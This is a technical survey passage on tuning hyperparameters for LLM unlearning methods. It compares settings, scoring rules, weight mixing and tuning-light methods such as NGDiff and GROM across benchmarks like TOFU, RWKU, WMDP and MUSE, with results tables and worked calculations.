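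For WMDP, Li and colleagues preferred Wikipedia text as retain data because closely related papers could restore the hazardous knowledge. But someone who removes particular code files wants the model to keep its knowledge of code, so other code is natural retain data. Same-domain retain data therefore suits example removal better than concept removal. Where the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep overlap heavily, another option is a method that limits the retain loss instead of weighting it.

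### Moving settings from TOFU to RWKU

RWKU tests the removal of knowledge about real public figures. Yüce and colleagues removed knowledge about ten people at once from Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. RWKU has no retain set, so they used texts about ten other people as one.

For RWKU, one study started with the settings chosen for TOFU but cut the learning rate tenfold for gradient difference, JensUn, weighted gradient ascent and SatImp. It cites *Unlearning That Lasts* for the finding that gradient difference and JensUn need much smaller learning rates on RWKU than on question-and-answer data. The researchers expected training to overshoot at the TOFU rates, but they don't explain why RWKU would need smaller ones.

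The next table shows their final settings for Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and for Phi-3-Mini on RWKU. They weight the forget and retain losses separately, so λ here is the retain weight divided by the forget weight.

| Method | Learning rate, TOFU | Learning rate, RWKU | λ, TOFU | λ, RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| JensUn | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 3.9 |
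| Weighted gradient ascent | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| SatImp | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| ATWU | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| SimNPO | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| NPO | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 34 | 0.13 |

From TOFU to RWKU, only the learning rate changed for gradient difference, whereas for NPO the learning rate stayed the same and λ fell by a factor of about 260. A user who retuned only the learning rate for NPO would not have tried the λ that this search selected.

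The results for gradient difference on RWKU support the concern about overshooting. Raising the learning rate from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ lowered the forget score from 0.053 to 0.033, but also lowered the score on related facts from 0.445 to 0.346. The model had almost nothing left to forget, so the extra training mostly caused damage. The best rate was close to the bottom of the range searched, so a lower one might have worked better. NPO still had a forget score of 0.236 at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, so RWKU does not require tiny learning rates for every method.

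The smaller rates don't necessarily conflict with the finding that models forget pre-trained knowledge more slowly, because a user has to lower the learning rate if related facts deteriorate too quickly, even when the target itself is hard to remove. Such rapid deterioration would fit the idea that models link facts about real people closely to other knowledge. But comparing the TOFU and RWKU runs can't establish this, because they also used different models, numbers of passes and learning-rate schedules.

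The changes in λ are also uncertain. Yüce and colleagues chose the RWKU values from only 20 trials per method, each with a single pass through the data. If very different values of λ gave similar scores, the search could have picked one largely by chance.

Their results within TOFU are more encouraging for reusing settings. They ran 50 trials per method on a one-billion-parameter model, moved the chosen settings to an eight-billion-parameter model, and retuned only the learning rate in five further trials. For eight of the nine methods, the best learning rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or less.

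RMU was the exception, with a best rate about 4.5 times higher on the larger model. Yüce and colleagues had kept its layer and steering coefficient c fixed, although the length of activations varies between models. RMU still achieved the third-best net score of the nine, 85.9. A full search on the larger model would have taken too much compute, so it is unknown how much the shortcut reduced performance.

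Retuning only the learning rate for a new model is most likely to work when the forget set, the retain set and the way the model learned the facts stay the same. The answers then have the same lengths, the same facts share passages, and both models probably start with similar probabilities for the target answers. λ and β depend on these properties, so they are less likely to need retuning. The learning rate can compensate for differences in how far each model's weights need to move.

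A new dataset can change all of these properties at once. In that case, trying a few values of λ well above and below the old one would show whether λ also needs retuning. Each trial should use a learning rate suited to the new data, because a rate that is far too low or too high can hide the effect of λ.

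## Choosing one configuration and comparing methods

To tune a method for a new dataset, a user runs it with many configurations, scores each edited model and keeps the best-scoring one. The outcome depends on which configurations they try, how they calculate the score and which data they use for it. Researchers who compare methods run one such search per method, so these choices can also determine which method appears best.

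### How the search works and what it costs

In a grid search, the user lists a few values for each setting and tries every combination. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores of earlier runs to predict which untried configuration is likely to do well, and tries that one next. It often needs fewer runs than a fine grid, but it still needs a score to maximise.

Dorna and colleagues nominally gave each method 27 trials on TOFU, but the grids they list contain only 20 configurations for gradient difference and 24 for SimNPO. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) used searches of 300 to 800 trials, and its search on WMDP took 20 hours.

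The cost varies greatly between benchmarks. Shkabrii and colleagues publish average running times for each method, and the last column below multiplies their figures for NPO by 27:

| Benchmark and hardware | Training, one run | Evaluation, one run | 27 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% version (one H200) | 1.4 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| WMDP, cybersecurity (two A100s) | 33 minutes | 11 minutes | 20 hours |
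| MUSE Books (two A100s) | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 55 hours |

On TOFU, evaluation takes twice as long as training. Evaluation can also cost money when a language model grades the answers. Yüce and colleagues put the grading fees for one full evaluation at about $180.

Running every method with the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, though it takes less compute than tuning each one. The LLaVA results in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* show that KL Min could rank above or below RMU, depending on which learning rate the two methods shared.

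### How the score decides the winner

Dorna and colleagues combine ten measures into three scores between 0 and 1. The forgetting score combines four measures of how much information about the forget set remains in the model. The utility score combines TOFU's own utility measure with the fluency of the model's answers to forget questions, because unlearned models often respond to those questions with gibberish.

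The privacy score uses four membership inference attacks, which are methods for inferring from a model's predictions whether it was trained on a given text. A model scores high if the attacks give about the same results on it as on a retrained model.

The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For SimNPO it is

3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 3 / 5.71 = 0.53

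Gradient difference has a privacy score of 0.00327, whose reciprocal is about 306, so its overall score is below 0.01 despite high scores for forgetting and utility. Without privacy, its score is

2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 2 / 2.30 = 0.87

The table shows how this changes the ranking for five of the eight methods:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall with privacy | Overall without privacy |
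|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Including privacy moves gradient difference from first to last among the eight methods, and SimNPO from sixth to first. The ranking also depends on the type of mean. With an ordinary average of the three scores, gradient difference would come second, at 0.59, behind SimNPO at 0.65.

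The last row shows the problem with leaving privacy out of the formula. The retrained model is the ideal on TOFU, but it scores only 0.47, below six of the eight methods. (Dorna and colleagues report 0.58 for it in both rankings.) Its forgetting score is only 0.31 because a retrained model can still guess parts of the answers about authors it never saw. Gradient difference scores higher because it forgets far more than retraining would.

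Dorna and colleagues had good reason to leave privacy out when they picked each method's configuration. Their privacy score compares the edited model with one retrained without the forget set, and anyone who had that retrained model could use it instead of unlearning. The attacks also require unseen texts of exactly the same kind as the forget set. For TOFU, the researchers could generate more fictitious authors, but a company that has to delete a customer's messages may have no equivalent texts.

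They therefore chose each configuration by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and then ranked the chosen models with privacy included. This puts gradient difference at a disadvantage. Its grid may have contained a milder run with a much better privacy score, but that run would not have been chosen because the selection rule favours strong forgetting. The score of 0.009 therefore depends on the selection rule as well as the method, and may not be the best gradient difference can do on all three scores.

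SimNPO may have benefited from the same procedure. Its forgetting score of 0.32 almost matches the retrained model's, but nobody tuned it to do so. The grid evidently contained no SimNPO run that forgot much more at the same utility, because the rule would have picked it. With a wider grid, the rule might have picked a configuration that forgot more but had worse privacy.

The measures that go into the score also differ in quality. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve of them on 60 models, half of which had trained on the facts in the forget set. For each measure, they calculated how often a model that knows the facts scores higher than one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. The word-overlap measure ROUGE reached 0.79 and extraction strength 0.92. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, reached 0.95 but did worse in a second test, in which the researchers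 briefly retrained unlearned models on the forget set. Many models that had passed as unlearned on the truth ratio picked up the facts faster than a model that had never known them. A search that uses only ROUGE or the truth ratio can therefore pick a configuration that hides the facts without removing them.

### Mixing the edited weights with the original ones

Two methods are easy to compare when both edited models have the same utility, because the better one is then the one that forgot more. Tuning rarely produces such a match. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, create one after the training has finished. They average the weights of the original model θ₀ and the edited model θ:

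mixed weights = (1 − m) · θ₀ + m · θ

The share m ranges from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the fully edited one. (The paper calls it α, which other papers use for the retain weight.) The paper finds the largest m at which the model keeps at least a fraction τ of its original extraction strength on the retain set, with τ = 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for the smaller Phi-1.5. It then compares extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

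In their tests, forgetting and retention both changed smoothly with m, so repeatedly halving the interval can find the right share. Each step requires an evaluation but no training. They argue that tuning is a poor way to match utility because results change abruptly with the settings, and even intensive tuning often failed to restore knowledge the model was meant to retain.

The next table gives their results for four methods on the 5% version of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. The original model scores 0.83 on the retain set and 0.77 on the forget set.

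| Method | Retain, before mixing | Forget, before mixing | Retain, after mixing | Forget, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| KL Min | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Before mixing, three methods appear to remove the target completely. Once mixing has restored most of the knowledge the models were meant to keep, the gradient-ascent model has also regained nearly everything it was meant to forget, while KL Min and NPO still suppress most of it.

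The match in utility is only approximate. With τ = 0.90, every model should score at least 0.745 on the retain set, but three of these four fall short. One likely reason is that the published search procedure returns the last share it tried, even if that share failed the test. Gradient ascent retained more knowledge than the other three, which somewhat exaggerates its disadvantage, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 0.6.

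#### The values this method recommends

Wang and colleagues used the mixed scores to tune each method. They recommend λ = 2 for gradient difference, λ = 10 for KL Min, and λ = 20 with β = 0.5 for NPO. For RMU on Llama-2-7B, they recommend a middle layer with a steering coefficient of 2, but the results in their main comparison match those from the tuning run with a coefficient of 4.

Their tuning results for gradient difference on Llama-2-7B show how far to trust such a recommendation. The table gives the extraction strength left on the forget set after mixing:

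| λ | TOFU 1% | TOFU 5% | TOFU 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Very large weights prevent forgetting. Among the small ones, λ = 2 works best on the 10% version, but λ = 4 leaves far less of the target on the 5% version. The recommended value is therefore a compromise between tasks, and a user with only one task could do better by trying both values.

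Some of the differences are probably noise. The tuning tables include one NPO configuration (β = 0.5, λ = 1) twice. On the 5% version with Llama-2-7B, it left 0.50 of the target in one table and 0.61 in the other. Gaps of about 0.1 between two methods or two values of λ are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and the 0.01 gap between KL Min and NPO is too small to rank them.

Tuning λ for NPO has a much larger effect. NPO came second of the six methods at λ = 20, but would have come fifth at λ = 1, the value that Wang and colleagues took from the original NPO paper. They tuned β first, with λ fixed at 1, and then tuned λ, which took 18 runs instead of the 80 needed to test every pair. This shortcut may have missed a better pair, because β changes how much retain weight NPO needs.

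Mixing doesn't remove the need to tune the training. With KL Min on the same task, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ left 0.10 of the target after mixing, compared with 0.54 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.41 at 10⁻⁶. Mixing only produces models on the straight line between the original and edited weights, and if training went badly, there may be no good models on that line. Mixing can also only weaken an edit, so it can't help when training has removed too little of the target.

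#### Objections to the calibration

Mixing still requires the user to choose τ, but it makes the judgement about how to balance forgetting and utility explicit rather than vague. Wang and colleagues report that the ranking of methods stays the same for every τ they tried, but their figures for Llama-2-7B contradict this. Gradient ascent leaves 0.12 of the target and ranks third of six when the model has to keep only 40% of its retained knowledge, but leaves 0.70 and ranks last when it has to keep 90%.

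Dorna and colleagues object that the procedure relies on extraction strength alone. They agree that the measure is robust, but say nobody has shown that it captures every aspect of forgetting. It also ignores over-unlearning, since a lower score always counts as better, even below that of a retrained model, and it doesn't check whether the model still writes fluently when asked about the removed topic. They add that researchers haven't settled whether to choose configurations with the same measures they later use to rank methods, and concede that their own benchmark has these weaknesses to a smaller degree.

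### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Shkabrii and colleagues run every method with many configurations and compare the resulting trade-off curves, instead of choosing one best configuration per method. Their study covers eight benchmark tasks and seven methods, including their own method, PINT, which trains the model so that its activations on forget text contain as little information as possible about the next token. The search covered about 2,400 configurations, or roughly 43 per method on each task, and took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

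Some researchers start from a method's published settings and extend the range in both directions until some runs barely change the model and others reach the target level of forgetting. They add intermediate values where a small change in a setting sharply changes the results. This reduces the risk of judging a method by a range that misses its useful settings.

The area under a curve summarises it in one number. Forgetting is measured on a scale where the original model gets 0 and the target gets 1, and utility is a fraction of the original model's. The height of the curve at each level of forgetting is the best utility among the runs that forget at least that much. A method that reaches the target without losing utility has an area of 1.

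Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has three configurations:

| Configuration | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The height is 1.00 up to a forgetting level of 0.22, 0.95 from there to 0.78, and 0.67 from there to 0.98. The area is 0.22 × 1.00 + 0.56 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.67 = 0.89. If the search had missed B, the area for the same method would be only 0.22 × 1.00 + 0.76 × 0.67 = 0.73. Comparing areas is therefore fair only if the search was about equally thorough for each method.

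Shkabrii and colleagues come closer to this than most, but they varied RMU's retain weight on only two of the eight tasks, WMDP biology and MUSE News, and its layer only on TOFU. PINT had an average area of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the best of the other methods. Searching more of the other methods' hyperparameter settings might narrow that gap.

The area also gives equal weight to every level of forgetting. Someone removing hazardous knowledge cares mostly about the end of the curve near the target, where two methods with similar areas can differ greatly. In one test, the researchers tried to remove the traces of random noise added to some training examples. PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91% of the model's utility, while the best of the other methods kept 63%.

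Plotting whole curves still requires choosing a measure of forgetting. On MUSE News, every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the removed articles as poorly as a retrained model did. When forgetting was measured by whether the model could still reproduce the articles word for word, PINT matched the retrained model and kept 91% of its utility, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU.

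A curve shows which method offers better options, but the user still has to pick one configuration from it. The user can set a minimum utility and, among the runs that meet it, choose the one that forgets most. Dorna and colleagues apply such a limit when they test measures of forgetting, discarding models that lost more than 20% of their utility because nobody would use them. When the goal is to remove specific training examples, the user should also avoid forgetting far more than would be expected of a model retrained without them.

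### Which data to use for tuning

In ordinary machine learning, researchers don't tune on the test data, because the model has to work on examples it has not seen. Dorna and colleagues argue that unlearning on TOFU and MUSE is different because the user knows exactly which examples the model has to forget, and this forget set stays the same after tuning. On their view, the user may therefore check the model on the forget set and adjust the settings until the model has forgotten those examples.

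This argument covers the examples themselves but not other wordings of the same facts. In Wang and colleagues' results for Phi-1.5 on the 5% version of TOFU, gradient ascent followed by mixing lowered extraction strength from 0.56 to 0.30 on the original forget answers, but only from 0.237 to 0.235 on paraphrased versions. A user who tuned on the original wording would have missed that the paraphrases showed almost no forgetting. Dorna and colleagues use paraphrased questions in their comparison for this reason.

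For concept removal, the forget set is only a sample of the knowledge to remove, so the user needs separate test questions. WMDP provides them, but choosing a configuration by its WMDP accuracy turns these questions into tuning data. If 27 edited models all guessed at random on the 1,273 biology questions, each would score about 25%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If their errors were independent, the lowest score would typically be between 22% and 23%, and reporting it would overstate the forgetting. Choosing the configuration on half of the questions and reporting the result on the other half avoids this bias.

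Separate data matters even more for utility, because the edited model has to keep far more knowledge than any retain set contains. Wang and colleagues set aside 400 retain examples that the model did not see during unlearning. TOFU's standard utility test includes questions from the retain set, and Shkabrii and colleagues found that NPO and UNDIAL scored higher on it than the original model. They attribute this to the retain loss, which trains the model on some of the test answers. A search that uses this score can select a larger λ than the user needs, because training on those answers can raise the score without preserving the model's other abilities.

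The utility questions also have to cover knowledge close to the target. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a model on the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. They tested both facts with wordings the model had not seen in training. RMU and PINT both reduced accuracy on the occupations to near chance. RMU also reduced accuracy on the same people's university subjects from 99% to 19%, even after a search over layers and other settings, while PINT kept it at 97%. A general knowledge test such as MMLU contains no questions about these people, so a search based on it could not have detected the loss.

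## Methods designed to need less tuning

Tuning can take days, and a new dataset may require another search. Several groups have therefore designed methods with fewer or less sensitive settings. Some methods calculate a setting during training, and others replace it with one that works over a wider range. These methods often still require a choice between forgetting and retaining, but in a different form.

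### Calculating λ and the learning rate during training

In gradient difference, no fixed retain weight λ suits the whole run. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Jin, Bu and colleagues, 2025) introduces normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), which avoids a fixed λ by scaling the forget and retain gradients to length 1 at every step.

Let g_r be the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set and g_f the gradient of the same loss on the forget set. With learning rate η, one step is

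new θ = θ − η · (g_r / ‖g_r‖ − g_f / ‖g_f‖)

The signs differ because the retain loss should fall and the forget loss should rise.

Suppose g_f has length 10 and g_r has length 0.5. In gradient difference with λ = 1, the forget gradient is 20 times as strong as the retain gradient. NGDiff makes them equally strong, which amounts to setting λ = 20 for that step. If the lengths later change to 2 and 1, the effective λ becomes 2.

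The scaling matters most when the two gradients point in similar directions, because a step that raises the forget loss then tends to raise the retain loss as well. The table shows how fast each loss changes per unit of learning rate, for very small steps and gradients of length 10 and 0.5:

| Cosine between the gradients | Retain loss, λ = 1 | Forget loss, λ = 1 | Retain loss, NGDiff | Forget loss, NGDiff |
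|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | +100 | −0.5 | +10 |
| 0.2 | +0.75 | +99 | −0.4 | +8 |
| 0.6 | +2.75 | +97 | −0.2 | +4 |

With λ = 1, gradient difference damages retained knowledge once the cosine between the forget and retain gradients exceeds 0.05. Jin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small NGDiff step lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss unless the gradients are exactly parallel. The proof covers plain gradient steps, but the experiments used Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the actual steps may not have this property.

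Normalising the gradients doesn't settle the learning rate. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, a model with about one billion parameters, NGDiff failed to remove the target at a fixed rate of 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴, its score on the retain set fell from 100% to about 50%. Jin and colleagues therefore recalculate the rate every ten steps. They measure the retain loss at the current weights (R), after a small trial step of size ξ in the direction of the update (R₋), and after an equal step in the opposite direction (R₊). They fit a parabola to the three values and move to its lowest point:

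η = [(R₊ − R₋) / 2ξ] / [(R₊ − 2R + R₋) / ξ²]

For example, if ξ = 10⁻⁴ and the three losses are R = 0.500, R₋ = 0.498 and R₊ = 0.504, the slope is 30, the curvature is 200,000 and the new rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The calculation omits the forget loss because that loss has no best step size. Jin and colleagues estimate that the extra measurements add less than 7% to the computation. In one TOFU run, the calculated rate rose from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to around 2 × 10⁻⁴.

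The next table gives their results on the 10% version of TOFU. Each cell shows the overlap with the correct answers, first on the forget set and then on the retain set. Every original model scores about 1.00 on both.

| Model | Gradient difference, λ = 1 | Gradient difference, λ = 9 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
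| GPT2-XL | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

With λ = 9, gradient difference left about 80% of the target in Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 but almost none in Falcon and GPT2-XL. NGDiff, which has no λ to tune, removed the target from all five models, but its retain score ranged from 0.43 to 1.00.

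On MUSE News, the results depended on the model. The three numbers below measure word-for-word recall of the forget articles, knowledge of their content, and knowledge of the retain articles:

| Model | Original | Gradient difference, λ = 9 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.56 / 0.76 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.04 / 0.46 / 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 / 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.26 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.17 / 0.35 |
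| Phi-1.5 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.37 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.39 | 0.13 / 0.08 / 0.21 | 0.00 / 0.09 / 0.03 |

NGDiff worked well on the two larger models but erased almost all the knowledge that the two smaller ones were meant to retain. Jin and colleagues say that the small models had limited capacity to learn the articles, and that NGDiff still performed well on these models. But gradient difference with λ = 9 preserved much more of this knowledge. NGDiff applies the same forgetting strength at every step, even when the model has little left to forget, which may explain the damage.

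NGDiff thus removes λ, and with it the user's main way of making forgetting milder or stronger. The number of passes through the data still partly controls this, but Jin and colleagues fixed it at 15 for every method. The automatic learning rate also doesn't work equally well with all methods. On Phi-1.5, it raised NGDiff's retain score from 0.61 to 0.75 but lowered that of gradient difference with λ = 9 from 0.99 to 0.42.

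### A limit on the retain loss

Instead of weighting the retain loss, a user can set a limit b and look for the strongest forgetting that respects it:

minimise F(θ) subject to R(θ) ≤ b

The limit is easier to interpret than λ. If R is the average cross-entropy per token, letting it rise by 0.05 means the typical probability of a retain token falls by about 5%. The effect of setting λ to 5, by contrast, depends on the sizes of both gradients.

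Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, use a strict version of this idea, in which the retain loss has to stay equal to its original value R₀. They enforce it with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts λ during training. The loss is

L(θ) = F(θ) + λ · (R(θ) − R₀) + (μ/2) · (R(θ) − R₀)²

The user sets the penalty coefficient μ. Training starts with λ = 0, and after each step λ increases by μ · (R(θ) − R₀). The retain weight therefore grows while the retain loss is above R₀ and shrinks if the loss falls below it. For an upper limit, the usual version replaces R₀ with b and doesn't let λ fall below zero.

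The penalty μ should be easier to set than λ because it mainly changes how quickly training finds the right λ. Suppose that retaining the model's knowledge requires λ = 10, and that the retain loss stays 0.05 above its limit until λ reaches that value. That takes 40 steps with μ = 5, 20 with μ = 10 and 10 with μ = 20. A very small μ could still allow damage before λ catches up, and a very large one could make λ overshoot.

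Cheng and colleagues tested three values of μ on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to sort the images into 20 broader groups and then made it forget the aquarium fish. The limit applied only to images outside the fish group. A second stage of training then repaired the damage to the other fish. Accuracy on the test images hardly depended on μ:

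| Model | Aquarium fish (to forget) | Other fish | All other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.00% | 80.00% | 85.33% |
| μ = 5 | 3.00% | 77.83% | 81.08% |
| μ = 10 | 2.33% | 78.17% | 81.10% |
| μ = 20 | 2.33% | 78.17% | 80.97% |

This is a narrow test, with a fourfold range of μ and one class to forget. The researchers also kept μ = 10 for all their datasets, which is somewhat stronger evidence, but they changed other settings. The learning rate in the first stage was 20 times higher on Tiny ImageNet, another image collection, than on CIFAR-100. They also had to cap the forget loss of each example, because limiting the retain loss doesn't stop the forget loss from growing. The cap was 10 for images and 5 for text, so an example's forget loss stops affecting training once the probability of its original label falls below about 0.005% for images or 0.7% for text.

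Their only experiment with text used RoBERTa to classify sentences as toxic or normal. The researchers first trained it with toxic sentences about LGBTQ people labelled as normal, then tried to remove the effect of these labels. In the test set, the share of such toxic sentences that the model classified as normal fell from 78% to 14%. Its accuracy on harmless sentences about the same group fell from 95% to 86%. A classifier with two labels is much simpler than a model that generates text, so the result gives little evidence about whether one value of μ would suit many language models.

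A limit on an average loss can also miss damage to individual examples. In their second stage, Cheng and colleagues first tried to improve accuracy on the other fish without changing the average loss on the forget images. The classifier began to recognise some aquarium fish again, but the average stayed level because higher losses on the remaining aquarium fish offset the lower losses on these. They fixed this by also penalising changes in the distribution of the losses. Without that penalty, accuracy on the forget images used in training ended at about 19% instead of 0%.

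A language model could lose some of the knowledge it should retain even if its average retain loss stays within a set limit. If the probability of one retain token in 100 falls from 0.95 to 0.01 and the others stay the same, the average retain loss rises by 0.046, which is within a limit of 0.05. The user therefore has to choose what the limit covers as well as how high it should be.

### Limits on how far forgetting can go

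A user can also make the stopping point less critical by making forgetting slow down or end by itself. NPO's brake does this gradually. UNDIAL instead gives each token to forget a fixed end point, with a score β lower than in the original model. If the token's original probability is p, the target is

p · e^(−β) / (1 − p + p · e^(−β))

For p = 0.9, the target is 0.31 when β = 3, 0.0004 when β = 10, and practically zero when β = 30. The downward push on the token's score equals the current probability minus the target, so it shrinks as the model approaches the target and reverses if the probability falls below it. The user still has to choose β, but its exact value matters little once the target is close to zero.

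A fixed end point for forget tokens doesn't protect other text that depends on the same weights. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) includes UNDIAL in two of its comparisons. On the 10% version of TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, UNDIAL lowered the probability of the forget answers from 0.88 to 0.18 and utility from 0.60 to 0.51, while SimNPO reached 0.06 and 0.56. On WMDP, UNDIAL reduced biology accuracy from 73% to 35% and MMLU accuracy from 65% to 45%, while NPO reached 27% and 51%. UNDIAL did not collapse in either test, but each time another method did better on both measures. These comparisons give only one result per task, so they don't show how stable UNDIAL is when its settings change.

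Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, keep the unlimited forget loss of gradient difference and limit the changes to the weights instead. In ordinary LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two small matrices, A and B. They pass each entry of this product through a sine function:

new W = W₀ + sin(ω · A·Bᵀ)

Here W₀ is the original matrix and ω is a frequency that the user sets. No entry of W can move more than 1 from its value in W₀, however large A and B become. The researchers apply this to the feedforward layers, where they found that weights and gradients grew fastest.

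They prove that pure gradient ascent on a simple feedforward network can make the weights or gradients of its last layer grow without limit. Their evidence for gradient difference comes from measurements. During 1,000 steps on TOFU with Phi-1.5, the length of the gradient reached about 100,000 with ordinary LoRA but stayed between 10 and 100 with the sine function. The next table gives their results on the 10% version of TOFU, including a version that uses tanh, another bounded function:

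| Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference with LoRA | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 |
| Gradient difference with LoRA and tanh | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference with LoRA and sine | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| ME+GD with LoRA, an earlier method | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Both bounded versions pass the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05, while ordinary LoRA falls far short of it. Garg and colleagues claim to improve on the strongest earlier method by about three orders of magnitude, but in their own results ME+GD also passes the threshold and keeps the same utility. The sine function clearly makes gradient difference work in this test, but its advantage over the best alternative is small.

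On MUSE News, the sine version lowered the knowledge score from 63.9 to 5.2 on the forget articles and from 55.2 to 42.1 on the retain articles. A retrained model scores 33.1 on the forget articles, so the edited model forgot more than example removal requires. Limiting the weights evidently didn't stop training at the right point.

The method adds a setting, ω, but it appears easy to choose. On TOFU, forget quality improved as ω rose to about 100 and then levelled off, while utility stayed stable. Results were also similar for LoRA ranks from 4 to 32. The user still has to choose a learning rate and a weight that balances forgetting against retaining. The limit is also loose, because a change of 1 would overwhelm a layer whose largest weight is 0.1. Limits on the loss can be too loose as well, as JensUn's failure on the smaller TOFU forget set showed.

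### Calculating the edit in one step

GROM involves no training. It edits one weight matrix at a time and calculates the best change directly, so the user doesn't have to choose a learning rate, an optimiser or a stopping point.

Let x be the input that a token produces at the chosen matrix W. Adding a matrix P to W changes the output by Px. On forget tokens, the change should equal a chosen vector d, and on retain tokens it should be zero. GROM finds the P that minimises

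mean over forget tokens of ‖Px − d‖² + λ · mean over retain tokens of ‖Px‖² + ν · ‖P‖²

The last term keeps the edit small. (The original formula also has a weight on the forget term, but dividing everything by that weight leaves the solution unchanged.) This is a least-squares problem with one exact solution:

P = [mean over forget tokens of d·xᵀ] · A⁻¹

A = mean over forget tokens of x·xᵀ + λ · mean over retain tokens of x·xᵀ + ν · I

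Here xᵀ is x written as a row, and I is the identity matrix. Finding the solution requires running the model on both kinds of text, without computing gradients.

The formula still contains the retain weight λ. If a forget token and a retain token produce the same input x of length 1, and ν is close to zero, the edit changes the output for both tokens by d / (1 + λ). With λ = 0, the forget token gets the full change, but so does the retain token. With λ = 9, both get a tenth of it. If the two inputs are at right angles, λ hardly matters. As in gradient training, the right value depends on how much the forget and retain texts overlap.

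The user also has to set the length of d. On TOFU and MUSE, d points in the direction that makes the next token of the forget text less likely. GROM multiplies it by a factor that depends on how often the token occurs in each set:

factor = 1 − (frequency in the retain text / frequency in the forget text), or 0 if this is negative

A name that makes up 0.4% of the forget text and 0.1% of the retain text gets a factor of 0.75, while a word that is equally common in both gets 0. This factor needs no tuning and protects common words. Without it, the overall score on MUSE News fell from 55.5 to 42.1.

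On WMDP, where the model only has to choose an option, d is instead a fixed random direction multiplied by a length c, much as in RMU. GROM scores each layer by how directly it contributes to the forget tokens and edits a block of neighbouring layers with a high average score, but the user decides how many layers to include.

GROM mainly reduces the time needed to try another hyperparameter value. On MUSE Books, one edit took 0.3 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for SimNPO. A user could calculate 27 edits in about eight minutes. Testing them would take another 81 minutes at the three minutes per evaluation that Shkabrii and colleagues report, for a total of about an hour and a half. GROM saves little time on the 10% version of TOFU, where it took 0.5 minutes and gradient difference took 0.8.

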